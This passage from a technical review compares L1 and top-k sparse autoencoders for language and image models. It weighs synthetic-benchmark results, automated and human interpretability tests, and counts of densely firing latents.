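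Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in SAEs for language models, where the true features are unknown. They reasoned that if an existing latent contains a trace of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove the trace. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million. Then they compared the original latents' decoder directions in the two versions, measured how far the difference lay along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measure for 64 random directions.

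In Gemma-2-2B, this measure fell steeply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. Batch top-k SAEs appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs, which would be expected if an L1 penalty removes some hedging between positively correlated features. This is the only result here that favours L1 in a real language model, and it is indirect. New latents, unlike random directions, tend to point where activations vary most, so an SAE whose decoder moved more for any reason during the extra training could also score higher. The comparison across widths also used k = 25 for batch top-k, far below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated for that layer. But when Chanin and colleagues varied L0 from about 5 to 200, the effect was minor compared with that of width.

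### L1 and batch top-k at the same L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, compared both kinds of SAE on a much larger artificial data set. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the features overlap, and an average input contains 34 of them. About two thirds of the features belong to trees. A feature in a tree can occur only if its parent does, and siblings cannot occur together, much as "dog" and "bird" both imply "animal" but exclude each other. The features also have weak random correlations. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

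The study trained L1, JumpReLU, batch top-k, Matryoshka batch top-k and Matching Pursuit SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time and subtracts each latent's contribution before picking the next. For the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a controller adjusted the penalty during training until L0 reached its target, so the comparison does not rely on SAEs whose L0 values are only close.

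The experiments used two scores for the latents. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of their directions. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector of its closest feature and combines precision, the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent fires.

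No SAE came close to recovering the features. The Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activation vectors contained the information. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision in every design. Batch top-k and JumpReLU were nearly equal, as they usually are on language models. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor latents. As feature overlap increased, its reconstruction improved while its MCC and F1 fell, which is another reason not to judge latents by reconstruction.

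In a version with deeper trees, the L1 SAEs scored poorly on reconstruction, MCC and F1, while batch top-k and JumpReLU scored in the middle. Absorption may be the reason, since trees consist of general and specific features and the L1 penalty encourages absorption more consistently than top-k does. This remains an interpretation, because neither MCC nor F1 separates absorption from other faults. Dead latents don't explain the poor scores, since they weren't a problem for the L1 SAEs. Batch top-k had more dead latents at an L0 of 15, despite its auxiliary loss.

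Making feature strengths more variable reversed the order. Features in the benchmark have an average strength of 4 to 5 when present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features the same standard deviation in strength and raised it from 0.5 to 10. At the high end, F1 fell for every design, but the L1 SAEs had the best MCC of all five. The researchers say they don't know why. One possibility is that the hard cut-off shared by batch top-k and JumpReLU discards weak occurrences of a feature completely, which leaves error for other latents to absorb, while a ReLU can keep them.

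Even the best SAEs are far from correct. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same data, one for each combination of the five designs and seven L0 values. Their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A cosine similarity of 0.79 is an angle of about 38 degrees, and a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest feature. MCC is an average, so an SAE may contain some accurate latents and some that match nothing. MCC stayed high at large L0, while F1 in most designs declined past an optimal L0, so latents with reasonable directions can evidently still fire at the wrong times.

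### More slots than features

In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) found that top-k SAEs did worse than L1 SAEs, but the values of k were unusually large. The simulated data imitated counts of gene activity. Three hidden variables, all multiplied by one shared random factor, determined five observed ones. Schuster trained a small autoencoder to compress the data into four dimensions, then trained SAEs with between 8 and 4,000 latents on the compressed vectors. Two of the three SAE designs, "vanilla" and "ReLU", were L1 SAEs that differed in whether they subtracted a bias before encoding. Their L1 weights ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. For the top-k SAEs, k ranged from 5% to 100% of the latents.

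Schuster counted how many latents had a correlation of at least 0.95 with each variable. A good SAE would have a strongly correlated latent for every variable and few duplicates. The vanilla SAEs balanced these two goals best, and the top-k SAEs did so worst. The best vanilla SAEs used an L1 weight of 0.001 and had one to five latents per variable. In top-k SAEs, the number of latents per variable grew roughly exponentially with width, whatever the percentage. In the L1 SAEs, the growth depended strongly on the L1 weight.

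The way Schuster set k explains much of this. The data have three hidden variables, but even the smallest setting keeps 5% of latents active, which is four out of 80 or 200 out of 4,000. Nearly all the wide top-k SAEs therefore had far more active latents than there were features, so duplicates are unsurprising. The L1 penalty does not fully prevent duplicates either. Two identical latents at half strength have the same total activation as one at full strength, so the penalty discourages spreading a feature over different directions but does not discourage exact copies. The experiment shows the danger of setting k too high, but gives little guidance on top-k SAEs for language models, which typically keep well under 1% of their latents active.

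In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) also found more splitting with more slots. They studied a block-sparse featurizer, whose units are blocks of several directions rather than single latents. This design is meant for features that trace out a curve or surface, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. They generated 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. Every input contained exactly four features. Their featurizer had 256 blocks of three directions each and kept the k blocks with the largest activations.

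The study matched each feature to the block whose firing correlated with it most and measured what share of the feature's variation that block reproduced. With k = 4, the average share was 0.77. Recovery got worse at k = 6, and at k = 8 every feature was spread across several blocks, as the theory predicts when there are more slots than needed. The study has no L1 version, so it cannot show whether a penalty would have prevented the splitting.

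Some features split between two blocks even at k = 4, when the features were independent and the number of slots was exactly right, so surplus slots were not the only cause. Using 128 blocks, one per feature, did not help. Which features split depended on the random seed, and each feature had a single block of its own in at least one of ten runs. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks through training and found that both blocks in a pair began to specialize in the same feature at about the same time, then drifted apart until they covered nearly perpendicular parts of it. They say they don't fully understand why.

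Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, makes the competition stricter. For each input, it goes through the blocks from largest to smallest and skips any block that overlaps by more than 0.1 with one it has already kept. Each time it skips a block, the kept block scores a win. If the overlap between two blocks ever passes 0.5, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other whenever both are candidates for the same input. The tournament starts only after about 16 passes through the data, since many blocks overlap early in training and later separate on their own. On data with correlated features, the share of well-recovered features rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

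Ordinary top-k compares units only by size, so it can select two that carry parts of the same feature. The tournament also compares what they represent. It is unclear whether this would help with single latents, because it would turn off a general latent whenever a larger absorbing latent overlapped with it, which could make absorption worse.

### Which language-model tests track the true features

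Researchers can also use artificial data to check the tests they apply to SAEs for language models. Chanin built artificial versions of three tests from SAEBench and compared their scores for the 35 SAEs with the two measures of true quality.

Sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a concept from a few latents, did best. On tasks whose features were frequent enough for the SAE to learn, its rank correlation with MCC was between 0.48 and 0.87. But it distinguishes poorly between good SAEs. When the classifier could use 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The classifier can evidently detect a feature by combining several impure latents.

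The other two tests remove latents and measure the effect on a classifier. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the latents for one class leaves related classes intact. At its standard setting of ten latents, its correlation with MCC was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal checks whether removing latents for an unwanted attribute stops a classifier from relying on it. Its correlation with MCC was 0.65 with ten latents removed and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten removed, an SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends using neither test. Automated interpretability scores could not be checked on this data, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

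### From chosen correlations to language models

Applying these results to a language model requires knowing its true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between decoder directions, which in their simulations was lowest at the correct value. As L0 varies, similarity has a clear minimum in Llama-3.2-1B but stays nearly flat over a long range in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. In both models, it rises sharply once L0 drops below about 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso advise using the measure to rule out values that are too low, not to find an exact optimum.

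There may be no single correct L0 for batch top-k, because one threshold has to work for every latent. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. The small simulations did not have this problem because a single L0 suited all their features.

The artificial features may also be too simple. All the simulations of Chanin and his co-authors assume that each feature is one direction. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained an ordinary top-k SAE on their lines and curves, the best latent for each feature captured only 0.36 of its variation on average. An SAE may also miss the features that produced the data, since it can find only those the network represents. In Schuster's larger simulation, with 100 hidden variables and 20,000 observed ones, individual latents of an L1 SAE tracked the observed variables and their immediate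 causes well, but not the original variables from which Schuster had generated everything else.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present SynthSAEBench as a minimum standard, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or how deep a hierarchy would be realistic. An SAE that fails when every feature really is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model, though success doesn't guarantee that it will. The benchmark's broad trends are more credible because it reproduces several patterns known from language models, including the nearly equal performance of batch top-k and JumpReLU SAEs and the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs despite their poor reconstruction.

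The comparison between L1 and batch top-k is less secure because the result depended on how much each feature's strength varied. To know which result applies to a language model, researchers would have to measure that variation in the model's true features, but they can observe it only through the activations of the SAEs they are trying to judge. The evidence also comes largely from one group. Chanin is an author of four of the six studies, including the only two that compare L1 with batch top-k on data with thousands of known features.

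## Whether people and language models can explain the latents

In a simulation, researchers can check each latent against the feature it should represent. For a real language model, they ask the easier question of whether a person or another language model can describe a latent's triggers well enough to predict when it will fire. A latent that responds to many unrelated things should be hard to describe, and predictions based on its description should be poor. The automated interpretability score measures how accurate such predictions are.

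### How SAEBench computes its score

Karvonen and colleagues score 1,000 latents in each SAE, leaving out dead ones. For each latent, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model and the SAE on 2 million tokens of text, in sequences of 128 tokens, and record where the latent fires.
2. Collect the sequences with the highest activations, plus others drawn with probability proportional to activation. Mark the tokens on which the latent fires, and ask a language model (GPT-4o mini) to describe what they have in common.
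3. Assemble a test of 14 unmarked sequences in random order: two with the highest activations, two drawn in proportion to activation, and ten random ones.
4. Give a judge, also a language model, the description and the 14 sequences, and ask which ones activate the latent. The score reflects the accuracy of the answers.

If accuracy means the share of correct answers, useful scores fall in a narrow range. When none of the ten random sequences activates the latent, a judge that always answered "none" would score 0.71 (10 of 14). A description that fits only the two strongest sequences would score 0.86 (12 of 14).

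The test also gives more weight to strong activations. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10 on ten sequences about chess and with strength 1 on 100 unrelated sequences. Sampling in proportion to activation is equally likely to pick from either group, so about three of the four activating test sequences will be about chess. With the description "chess", the judge gets 13 of 14 right and the latent scores 0.93, although the description is wrong for 91% of the sequences where the latent fires. This matters for comparing the two kinds of SAE because a ReLU keeps weak activations, while a top-k SAE sets many of them to zero.

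### Other ways to test an explanation

An older method tests an explanation by using it to predict the strength of each activation. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed the language model Gemini Flash a list of sequences with a latent's activations, rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Gemini Flash wrote an explanation, then used it to predict the activation on every token of the same sequences, with the true values hidden. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. A high correlation shows that the explanation summarizes those sequences well, but it is weaker evidence that the explanation fits new text.

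Gao and colleagues used a method that needs less compute and describes a latent by short token patterns, or n-grams. A program takes up to 16 random activations of the latent and cuts each text from the front to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with padding. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. Checking patterns takes little compute, so they could measure precision (the share of predicted firings that are real) as well as recall (the share of real firings that the patterns predict). They measured recall on another 16 random activations. A latent for sarcasm would score badly under this method however consistently it fired, because no short token pattern identifies sarcasm.

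In August 2024, Anthropic described two tests that don't use a written description of the latent. In the sort test, its language model Claude sees the strongest examples for two latents and predicts which of the two a further example would activate. In the contrastive test, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. Claude then looks at the strongest examples for a latent that fires on only one of the sentences and predicts which sentence that is. Guessing gives 50% on both tests. Anthropic developed the contrastive test because latents often don't fire on everything they seem to represent. For example, a latent that seems to represent flowers may fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

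| Test | What the judge receives | What the judge predicts | Activations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | A description | Which of 14 sequences activate the latent | Mostly strong ones |
| Simulation | An explanation | The activation on every token | Those used to write the explanation |
| N-grams | Token patterns (the judge is a program) | Whether the latent fires | A random sample |
| Sort | The strongest examples for two latents | Which latent a further example activates | Other examples from the data |
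| Contrastive | A latent's strongest examples | Which of two similar sentences activates it | Any, optionally weighted by strength |
| Human rating | Examples from the full range | Nothing; the rater decides whether they share one concept | The full range |

All six tests concern what a latent detects. In the same update, Anthropic also tried to explain what a latent writes to a language model's activations. It added the latent's decoder direction to the activations at the "X" in "The meaning of the word X is" and let the model finish the sentence. A latent for "big" in an 18-layer model produced "big", but a latent for Michael Jordan produced "to go" at low strength and "he is the greatest of all time" at high strength. The method also succeeded less often on larger models, and it is too erratic to rank SAE designs.

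### Top-k and L1 latents under the same test

In the most direct comparison, Gao and colleagues trained top-k and L1 SAEs of equal width on GPT-2 small and compared them at similar L0. The n-gram explanations of top-k latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for L1 latents and slightly lower precision (more than 0.9 times as high). For instance, if the L1 explanations had a recall and precision of 0.40, the top-k explanations would have a recall above 0.60 and a precision above 0.36, which would raise the F1 score from 0.40 to above 0.45.

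Recall would fall if a latent had many weak activations that shared no pattern with the others. Gao and colleagues take the result as evidence that top-k latents have fewer spurious activations, because the ranking sets weak ones to zero. If this is the whole explanation, the two kinds of SAE may have learned equally good directions and differ only in the cut-off. Imposing a cut-off on a trained L1 SAE might then close most of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that this sometimes helps reconstruction, so it would be worth running the n-gram test on such an SAE too. The result also comes from only one layer of a small model, and the L1 baseline used the 2023 recipe.

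Top-k ranking doesn't remove every stray activation. Gao and colleagues thought that most latents in their top-k SAEs for GPT-2 were interpretable even on randomly sampled activations. For GPT-4, however, they judged a large fraction of the random activations to be "not yet adequately monosemantic".

In June 2024, Anthropic compared top-k and Gated SAEs with standard ones in an update that it asked readers to treat like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Anthropic found top-k and Gated latents similarly interpretable, except that top-k SAEs had more latents that activated very often, and these were harder to interpret when L0 was high.

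In a larger comparison in the August 2024 update, Anthropic tested six SAE variants on a medium-sized language model, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. The standard SAE had about 260,000 latents and 400 million training tokens. The newer variants, which reduce shrinkage and in some cases also remove weak activations, scored better than the standard L1 SAE on the sort and contrastive tests, but the differences among them were too small for the tests to distinguish. The result therefore supports the newer designs as a group, but not hard competition in particular.

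Two choices in the August comparison favoured this outcome. Anthropic kept three of its many candidate metrics, choosing ones that improved reliably as the training loss of standard SAEs fell. It strongly believed, from earlier experiments, that a lower loss means better latents. Selecting metrics this way would have removed any that detected a real fault that worsens as the loss falls. Anthropic also compared the variants at equal reconstruction error, so it compared L1 SAEs with a high L0 to newer SAEs with a lower L0.

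In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often improves the automated interpretability score. Some of this improvement may be unrelated to what the latents represent. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 640, the average latent fires on 3.9% of tokens. If its activations were scattered at random, 99% of 128-token sequences would contain at least one. At an L0 of 20, only about 14% would. Unless the benchmark's ten random sequences exclude those where the latent fires, the judge has to recognize many more incidental, often weak activations at high L0. Real activations cluster, so the effect is smaller than this calculation suggests, but in the same direction.

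The L1 SAE's disadvantage is less clear in SAEBench, which plots scores against L0. Karvonen and colleagues name five of their eight metrics on which other designs outperform it, and automated interpretability is not one of them. They note that researchers have struggled to find statistically significant differences between designs using automated interpretability. Batch top-k has the best reconstruction of the seven designs when L0 is below 100, but they report no matching lead in interpretability. In a post about the benchmark, they say that top-k, batch top-k, Gated, JumpReLU and p-annealing SAEs are often difficult to tell apart on its metrics.

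The earliest SAEBench results looked better for top-k. Scores rose throughout training, and top-k SAEs reached a given score with fewer training tokens than L1 SAEs. But the L1 SAEs in that release followed the 2023 recipe, and many of their latents were dead. The later release switched to the April 2024 recipe, so a fault in the older recipe may have caused part of the early difference.

These results are compatible if top-k's main advantage is that it removes weak activations. Using a test that samples activations at random, Gao and colleagues found a clear difference at similar L0. SAEBench also compares autoencoders at similar L0, but its test favours strong activations, and the difference is hard to see. Anthropic's newer variants also had the advantage of a lower L0. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the tests also used different language models and judges.

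### What human raters found

In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked five people to rate latents from 81 SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs covered three designs (Gated, top-k and JumpReLU), three layers, three positions within each layer, and L0 values close to 20, 75 and 150. Each rater judged one latent from every SAE, in random order and without knowing its design. They saw examples from the full range of activations, weak as well as strong, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent was mostly monosemantic. The distribution of the 405 ratings was similar across the three designs.

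The study had 135 ratings per design, which may be too few to detect a moderate difference. If about 60% of the ratings for two designs were "yes", a 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 12 percentage points either way. The study also did not include a plain L1 SAE, so it cannot directly show whether top-k latents are easier or harder to interpret than L1 latents.

The earlier study of Gated SAEs allows an indirect comparison between top-k and L1 latents. Its human raters found Gated latents about as interpretable as those of an L1 baseline. Together, the two studies suggest that top-k latents are about as interpretable as L1 latents, but the inference is weak. The studies used different language models, and neither found a clear difference between its designs, which does not show that the designs were equal. If both comparisons had a margin of error of 12 points,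 the combined margin would be about 17. Gated SAEs also select latents by a threshold, so they may share some of top-k's advantage over L1. The studies could have missed a small improvement from L1 to Gated and another from Gated to top-k.

The automated part of the JumpReLU study had similar results. Rajamanoharan and colleagues simulated the activations of 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The mean correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but the scores of individual latents within each design varied far more than the means did. The analysis also pooled SAEs with very different L0 values.

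### Adding a penalty before the ranking

*Beyond the Hard Budget* tests sparse autoencoders that keep the top-k ranking and add a penalty. It uses three image models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and a supervised vision transformer) and two image collections, with 8,192 latents and k set to 32, 64 or 128. The more successful of its two penalties is an L1 penalty on activations outside the top k. It applies only to latents that reach the top k for another image in the same batch, because penalizing latents that are never selected would make many of them permanently inactive.

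The main measure in this study is a monosemanticity score. Write $w_i$ for a latent's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of the image model's representations of images $i$ and $j$. The latent's score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j},$$

the average similarity of the images that activate it. The weights multiply, so a pair of images with activations of 0.1 counts a hundredth as much as a pair with activations of 1. A second measure, binary purity, is the share of the activating images that belong to the latent's most common class, with every activation counted equally. Weighted purity is the same share with each image weighted by its activation. These are the average scores on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at k = 32, before and after adding the penalty:

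| Image model | Monosemanticity | Binary purity | Weighted purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 → 0.526 | 0.220 → 0.278 | 0.290 → 0.357 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 → 0.594 | 0.285 → 0.310 | 0.358 → 0.382 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.346 → 0.474 | 0.244 → 0.384 | 0.417 → 0.553 |

Reconstruction stayed about the same. Weighted purity is higher than binary purity in every row, including those without the penalty. Weak activations of top-k latents therefore match the dominant class less often than strong ones do, so the ranking has not removed the problem that Gao and colleagues saw in L1 SAEs. Inspecting individual latents in the supervised model gave consistent results. With the penalty, even the images that activated a latent most weakly showed its main concept, whereas in the ordinary top-k SAE the images became less coherent as the activation fell.

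The design of top-k suggests why. When a latent narrowly misses the top k on an image, the reconstruction loss provides no gradient to lower its activation there. On another image where other latents have lower activations, the same activation may be in the top k. The penalty lowers activations that narrowly miss, so the latent is less likely to fire on images that have little to do with its concept.

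The gains suggest that, at least in these image models, hard selection alone leaves latents less selective than they could be at the same reconstruction quality. They don't show that L1 latents are more selective than top-k latents, because the comparisons are between top-k SAEs with and without a penalty. The experiment closest to a test of the ordinary L1 penalty counts against it. On one image collection, with k = 64, reconstruction deteriorated faster as the penalty grew and monosemanticity reached a lower peak when the penalty covered all activations than when it covered only the unselected ones.

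The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret. The researchers chose the penalty's strength to maximize monosemanticity on validation images while keeping reconstruction level. This choice probably doesn't explain the gains, because monosemanticity improved over a broad range of strengths and they measured it on separate test images where they could. The choice of k can matter just as much as the penalty. For the supervised model on ImageNet, adding the penalty at k = 64 raised monosemanticity from 0.239 to 0.309. Halving k to 32 instead raised it to 0.346, but also made reconstruction worse.

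A latent's maximum purity depends on how often it fires. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 in each class. At k = 32, the average latent fires on 32 × 50,000 / 8,192 ≈ 195 of them, so a latent that fires at the average rate can have a binary purity of at most 50/195, or 0.26. At k = 128, the limit is 0.064. The supervised model's score of 0.384 with the penalty is possible only if latents fire at unequal rates or if fewer than 32 fire on some images. Part of the increase could therefore come from more latents firing rarely, since the average counts a rare latent as much as a frequent one. Narrow latents also score better on both measures. A latent for dogs in general would have low purity because ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds.

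### What a high score can miss

Descriptions that are too broad can also score well with language models. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that predicts activation on every "stop" scored high under the simulation method, because it covers all the real activations and the score depends mostly on recall. SAEBench uses only ten random sequences to catch false predictions. If one random sequence in 50 contained "stop" without activating the latent, the description "the word stop" would cause an average of 0.2 errors in 14 answers, for a score of about 0.99.

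Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose latents are sparser and more specific. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability generally improves with width in all seven designs. Some of that improvement may be real, but the random sequences are also easier to reject when latents activate more rarely. Measuring precision would help to separate these two effects, but Gao and colleagues could do so only for n-grams.

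A high automated interpretability score also doesn't show that the language model uses the feature. Karvonen and colleagues trained two sets of top-k SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-1B, one on the trained model and one on a copy with random weights. Each SAE had 16,000 latents and was trained on 100 million tokens. The SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher than those for the random copy. Both sets scored far above the entries of the activation vector, which Karvonen and colleagues call a notably weak baseline. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing.

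A random network can produce describable latents because its activations still carry information about the input. In the same experiment, classifiers given the full activation vector identified the tested concepts with 84% accuracy in the random network and 94% in the trained one. A latent that fires on one word can be easy to describe in either network. Its score measures how predictably it fires, and that predictability may come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. This is less of a problem when comparing two SAEs for the same trained model, but high scores for both still don't show that either has found the model's features.

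Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the opposite case, a random SAE on a trained language model. Its latents had much lower simulation scores than those of trained SAEs, but the average was still clearly above zero. Together, these results suggest that the scores can separate a trained SAE from random directions more easily than a trained network from a random one.

The most serious limitation for comparing L1 with top-k is that a judge could answer all 14 questions correctly using the description of a composed latent, such as the one for hostile book reviews. The sort and contrastive tests have the same limitation, because the latent's strongest examples would show hostile book reviews and the judge would look for more of them.

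Absorption can also go unnoticed. Suppose a latent for birds never fires on penguins because a more specific latent fires on them instead. The description "birds" will be right on every activating sequence, and the ten random sequences will rarely mention penguins. Latents that share a distributed feature can each have a good description too. The tests measure whether a description predicts a latent's activations, but detecting these faults requires checking whether the latent fires whenever its feature is present.

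Explanation scores are better suited to finding mixed latents, although a description can list the alternatives, such as "Korean text or HTTP requests", and a judge can use the list successfully. The score should fall when a latent has too many unrelated causes to list, or when the description leaves out causes that produce only weak activations. But both loss functions mainly encourage composed latents and absorption, so the two kinds of SAE could have similar explanation scores even if one combines features much more often than the other.

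Averaging over latents also hides any difference in how well people and models can explain dense latents, the ones that fire most often. In the JumpReLU study, fewer than 0.06% of latents in any SAE were dense, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average. An average score could stay almost unchanged even if dense latents were impossible to explain.

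## How often latents fire and what the very frequent ones do

A latent's activation frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires. Researchers measure it by running text through the language model and the SAE and counting those tokens. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 10 million tokens, and excluded special tokens such as the start-of-text marker.

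The firing frequencies of all the latents in an SAE add up to L0, the average number of latents active per token. With 131,072 latents and an L0 of 80, the average frequency is 0.06%. A latent that fires on a third of tokens is active more than 500 times as often as the average latent.

A latent that fires very often is hard to describe because the description has to predict so much. For a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, knowing whether it fires on a given token provides about 0.01 bits of information on average. For one that fires on a third of tokens, the figure is 0.92 bits, about 80 times as much. Few topics are present on a third of all tokens, so the cause is more likely to be something like grammar or position, which a reader won't easily notice in a handful of examples. The usual tests also work badly at this frequency. If the activations are scattered through the text, almost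 every sequence contains some, so a judge asked to pick out the sequences without any will find almost none. The n-gram test, by contrast, becomes too easy. Gao and colleagues warn that dense token patterns are trivial to explain, since a prediction that the latent will fire is often right by chance.

### What frequent firing costs in training

If latent $i$ fires on a share $f_i$ of tokens, with an average activation of $m_i$ when it fires, the L1 penalty on it adds $\lambda f_i m_i$ to the average loss per token. In a top-k SAE, it takes up an average of $f_i$ of the $k$ slots per token, whatever the size of its activations. For example, if two latents each fire on 40% of tokens, with average activations of 0.5 and 10 when they fire, their L1 penalties are $0.2\lambda$ and $4\lambda$, but in a top-k SAE each takes up an average of 0.4 slots.

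This difference might explain why top-k SAEs have more dense latents. However, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a penalty on L0 depends only on how often latents fire on average, so it can be the same whether all latents fire rarely or a few fire constantly and the rest hardly ever. They add that much the same is true of top-k. But the L1 penalty is also proportional to frequency, so it doesn't single out frequent latents either. It differs only in that it also depends on the size of the activations.

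A strong, frequent signal is still worth representing under the L1 penalty. By the shrinkage formula, representing an amount $a$ of a direction lowers the loss by $(a - \lambda/2)^2$, which is about 90 out of 100 when λ = 1 and $a$ = 10. The penalty should discourage dense latents whose activations are large compared with what they contribute to the reconstruction, such as several latents that partly cancel one another. These latents can persist under top-k as long as using their slots for other latents wouldn't lower the loss further.

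A direct test would be to train the same SAE with and without an activation penalty and count the dense latents in each. One of the researchers behind the JumpReLU SAE guessed that replacing its penalty with L1 would remove the very frequent latents, but had not checked.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, which studied the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. In GPT-2 this direction accounts for 97% of the variance because a few activations are extremely large. A top-k SAE with k = 64 reconstructed it using about 65 latents that each pointed only partly along it, and their components in other directions cancelled out. As in the earlier example of two latents that share the colour red, the total activation is larger than a single aligned latent would need, and top-k does not penalize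 the excess.

Delisle and Tan then added a penalty on the sum of activations to the top-k loss. At the strongest setting, L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5 and the reconstruction hardly changed, but the number of latents pointing partly along the main direction rose from 65 to about 1,300. The simple theory would predict only one. So the penalty affects how a top-k SAE represents a dominant direction, even when L0 and reconstruction error barely change. It is still unknown whether the penalty affects the number of dense latents, because the experiment measured agreement between training runs rather than how often latents fire. Latents along this direction needn't be dense, either. In Llama-3.1-8B, they fire almost exclusively on the first token.

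### Counts in trained SAEs

The clearest counts come from the JumpReLU study, which trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B.

| Threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 10% of tokens | Top-k and JumpReLU SAEs consistently have more such latents than Gated SAEs |
| More than 1% of tokens | Gated SAEs have about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 is high |

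At both thresholds, JumpReLU SAEs had at most as many frequent latents as top-k SAEs. In the sparsest SAEs, the share of latents that fired more than 10% of the time dropped close to zero.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the SAEs by how much the language model's predictions worsened when each SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. Gated SAEs need a higher L0 to do equally well, so their latents fire more often on average, which may be why so many have frequencies above 1%. This higher average makes it more striking that so few have frequencies above 10%. JumpReLU SAEs form dense latents without ranking them, so ranking can't be necessary. Both designs use a threshold, but only Gated SAEs train with an L1 penalty. This fits the explanation that the L1 penalty discourages very frequent firing, though the two designs also differ in other parts of their losses.

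Dense latents made up less than 0.06% of the latents in every SAE, or at most 78 latents. If 78 latents each fire on at least 10% of tokens, they would supply an average of at least 7.8 active latents per token. L0 was below 100 here, so they would account for at least one in 13 active latents. Someone who looks at the latents active on a particular token will therefore usually see several dense ones, even though they are rare in a random sample of latents.

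These counts don't cover plain L1 or batch top-k SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues reported how many latents fire on each token in a batch top-k SAE, not how many tokens each latent fires on. In theory, batch top-k should discourage some dense latents, because each activation kept on an easy token leaves one fewer for harder tokens. But a latent with large activations on most tokens would still be dense.

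The median firing frequency of an SAE's latents is a poor guide to how many dense latents it has. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three kinds of SAE at an L0 of 32. The median latent fired on 0.43% of tokens in a top-k SAE, on 1.10% in an end-to-end SAE (trained to preserve the language model's output), and on 0.24% in a gradient SAE (which also uses the language model's gradients to choose the k latents). The gradient SAE had the lowest median but the most latents that fired on over 10% of tokens.

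This kind of trade-off is likely because the sum of frequencies is fixed. If L0 and width stay the same and most latents fire less often, others must fire more often. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) describes an SAE trained to reconstruct well at every number of active latents from 1 to 128. Its frequencies were skewed towards lower values than those of a standard SAE with k = 128. If both SAEs activate 128 latents per input and have equal numbers of live latents, their average frequencies must be equal, so the shift is weak evidence about whether dense latents became rarer.

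### When k approaches the number of dimensions

A top-k SAE with a large k can also reconstruct well by learning the k directions that explain the most variance and using them on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis does. Gao and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions, by measuring how often the 768 most frequent latents fired on average. With some settings, many dense latents appeared from about k = 256, and especially at k = 512. At k = 512, the reconstruction error also depended much less on the number of latents.

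High firing rates are partly due to having few latents relative to k. In the narrowest SAE, which has 2,048 latents, k = 512 forces the average latent to fire on 25% of tokens. With 32,768 latents, the same k would give an average of only 1.6%, so many dense latents there would reflect a solution found in training rather than a shortage of latents.

Gao and colleagues found the latents at k = 512 noticeably less interpretable, though they describe this as an anecdotal impression. An automated explanation score, computed on 400 random latents per SAE, partly identified the dense region. But the latents of the narrowest SAE at k = 512 scored as easy to explain on the n-gram test, for the reason given above. Removing single latents also began to have more diffuse effects on the model's output.

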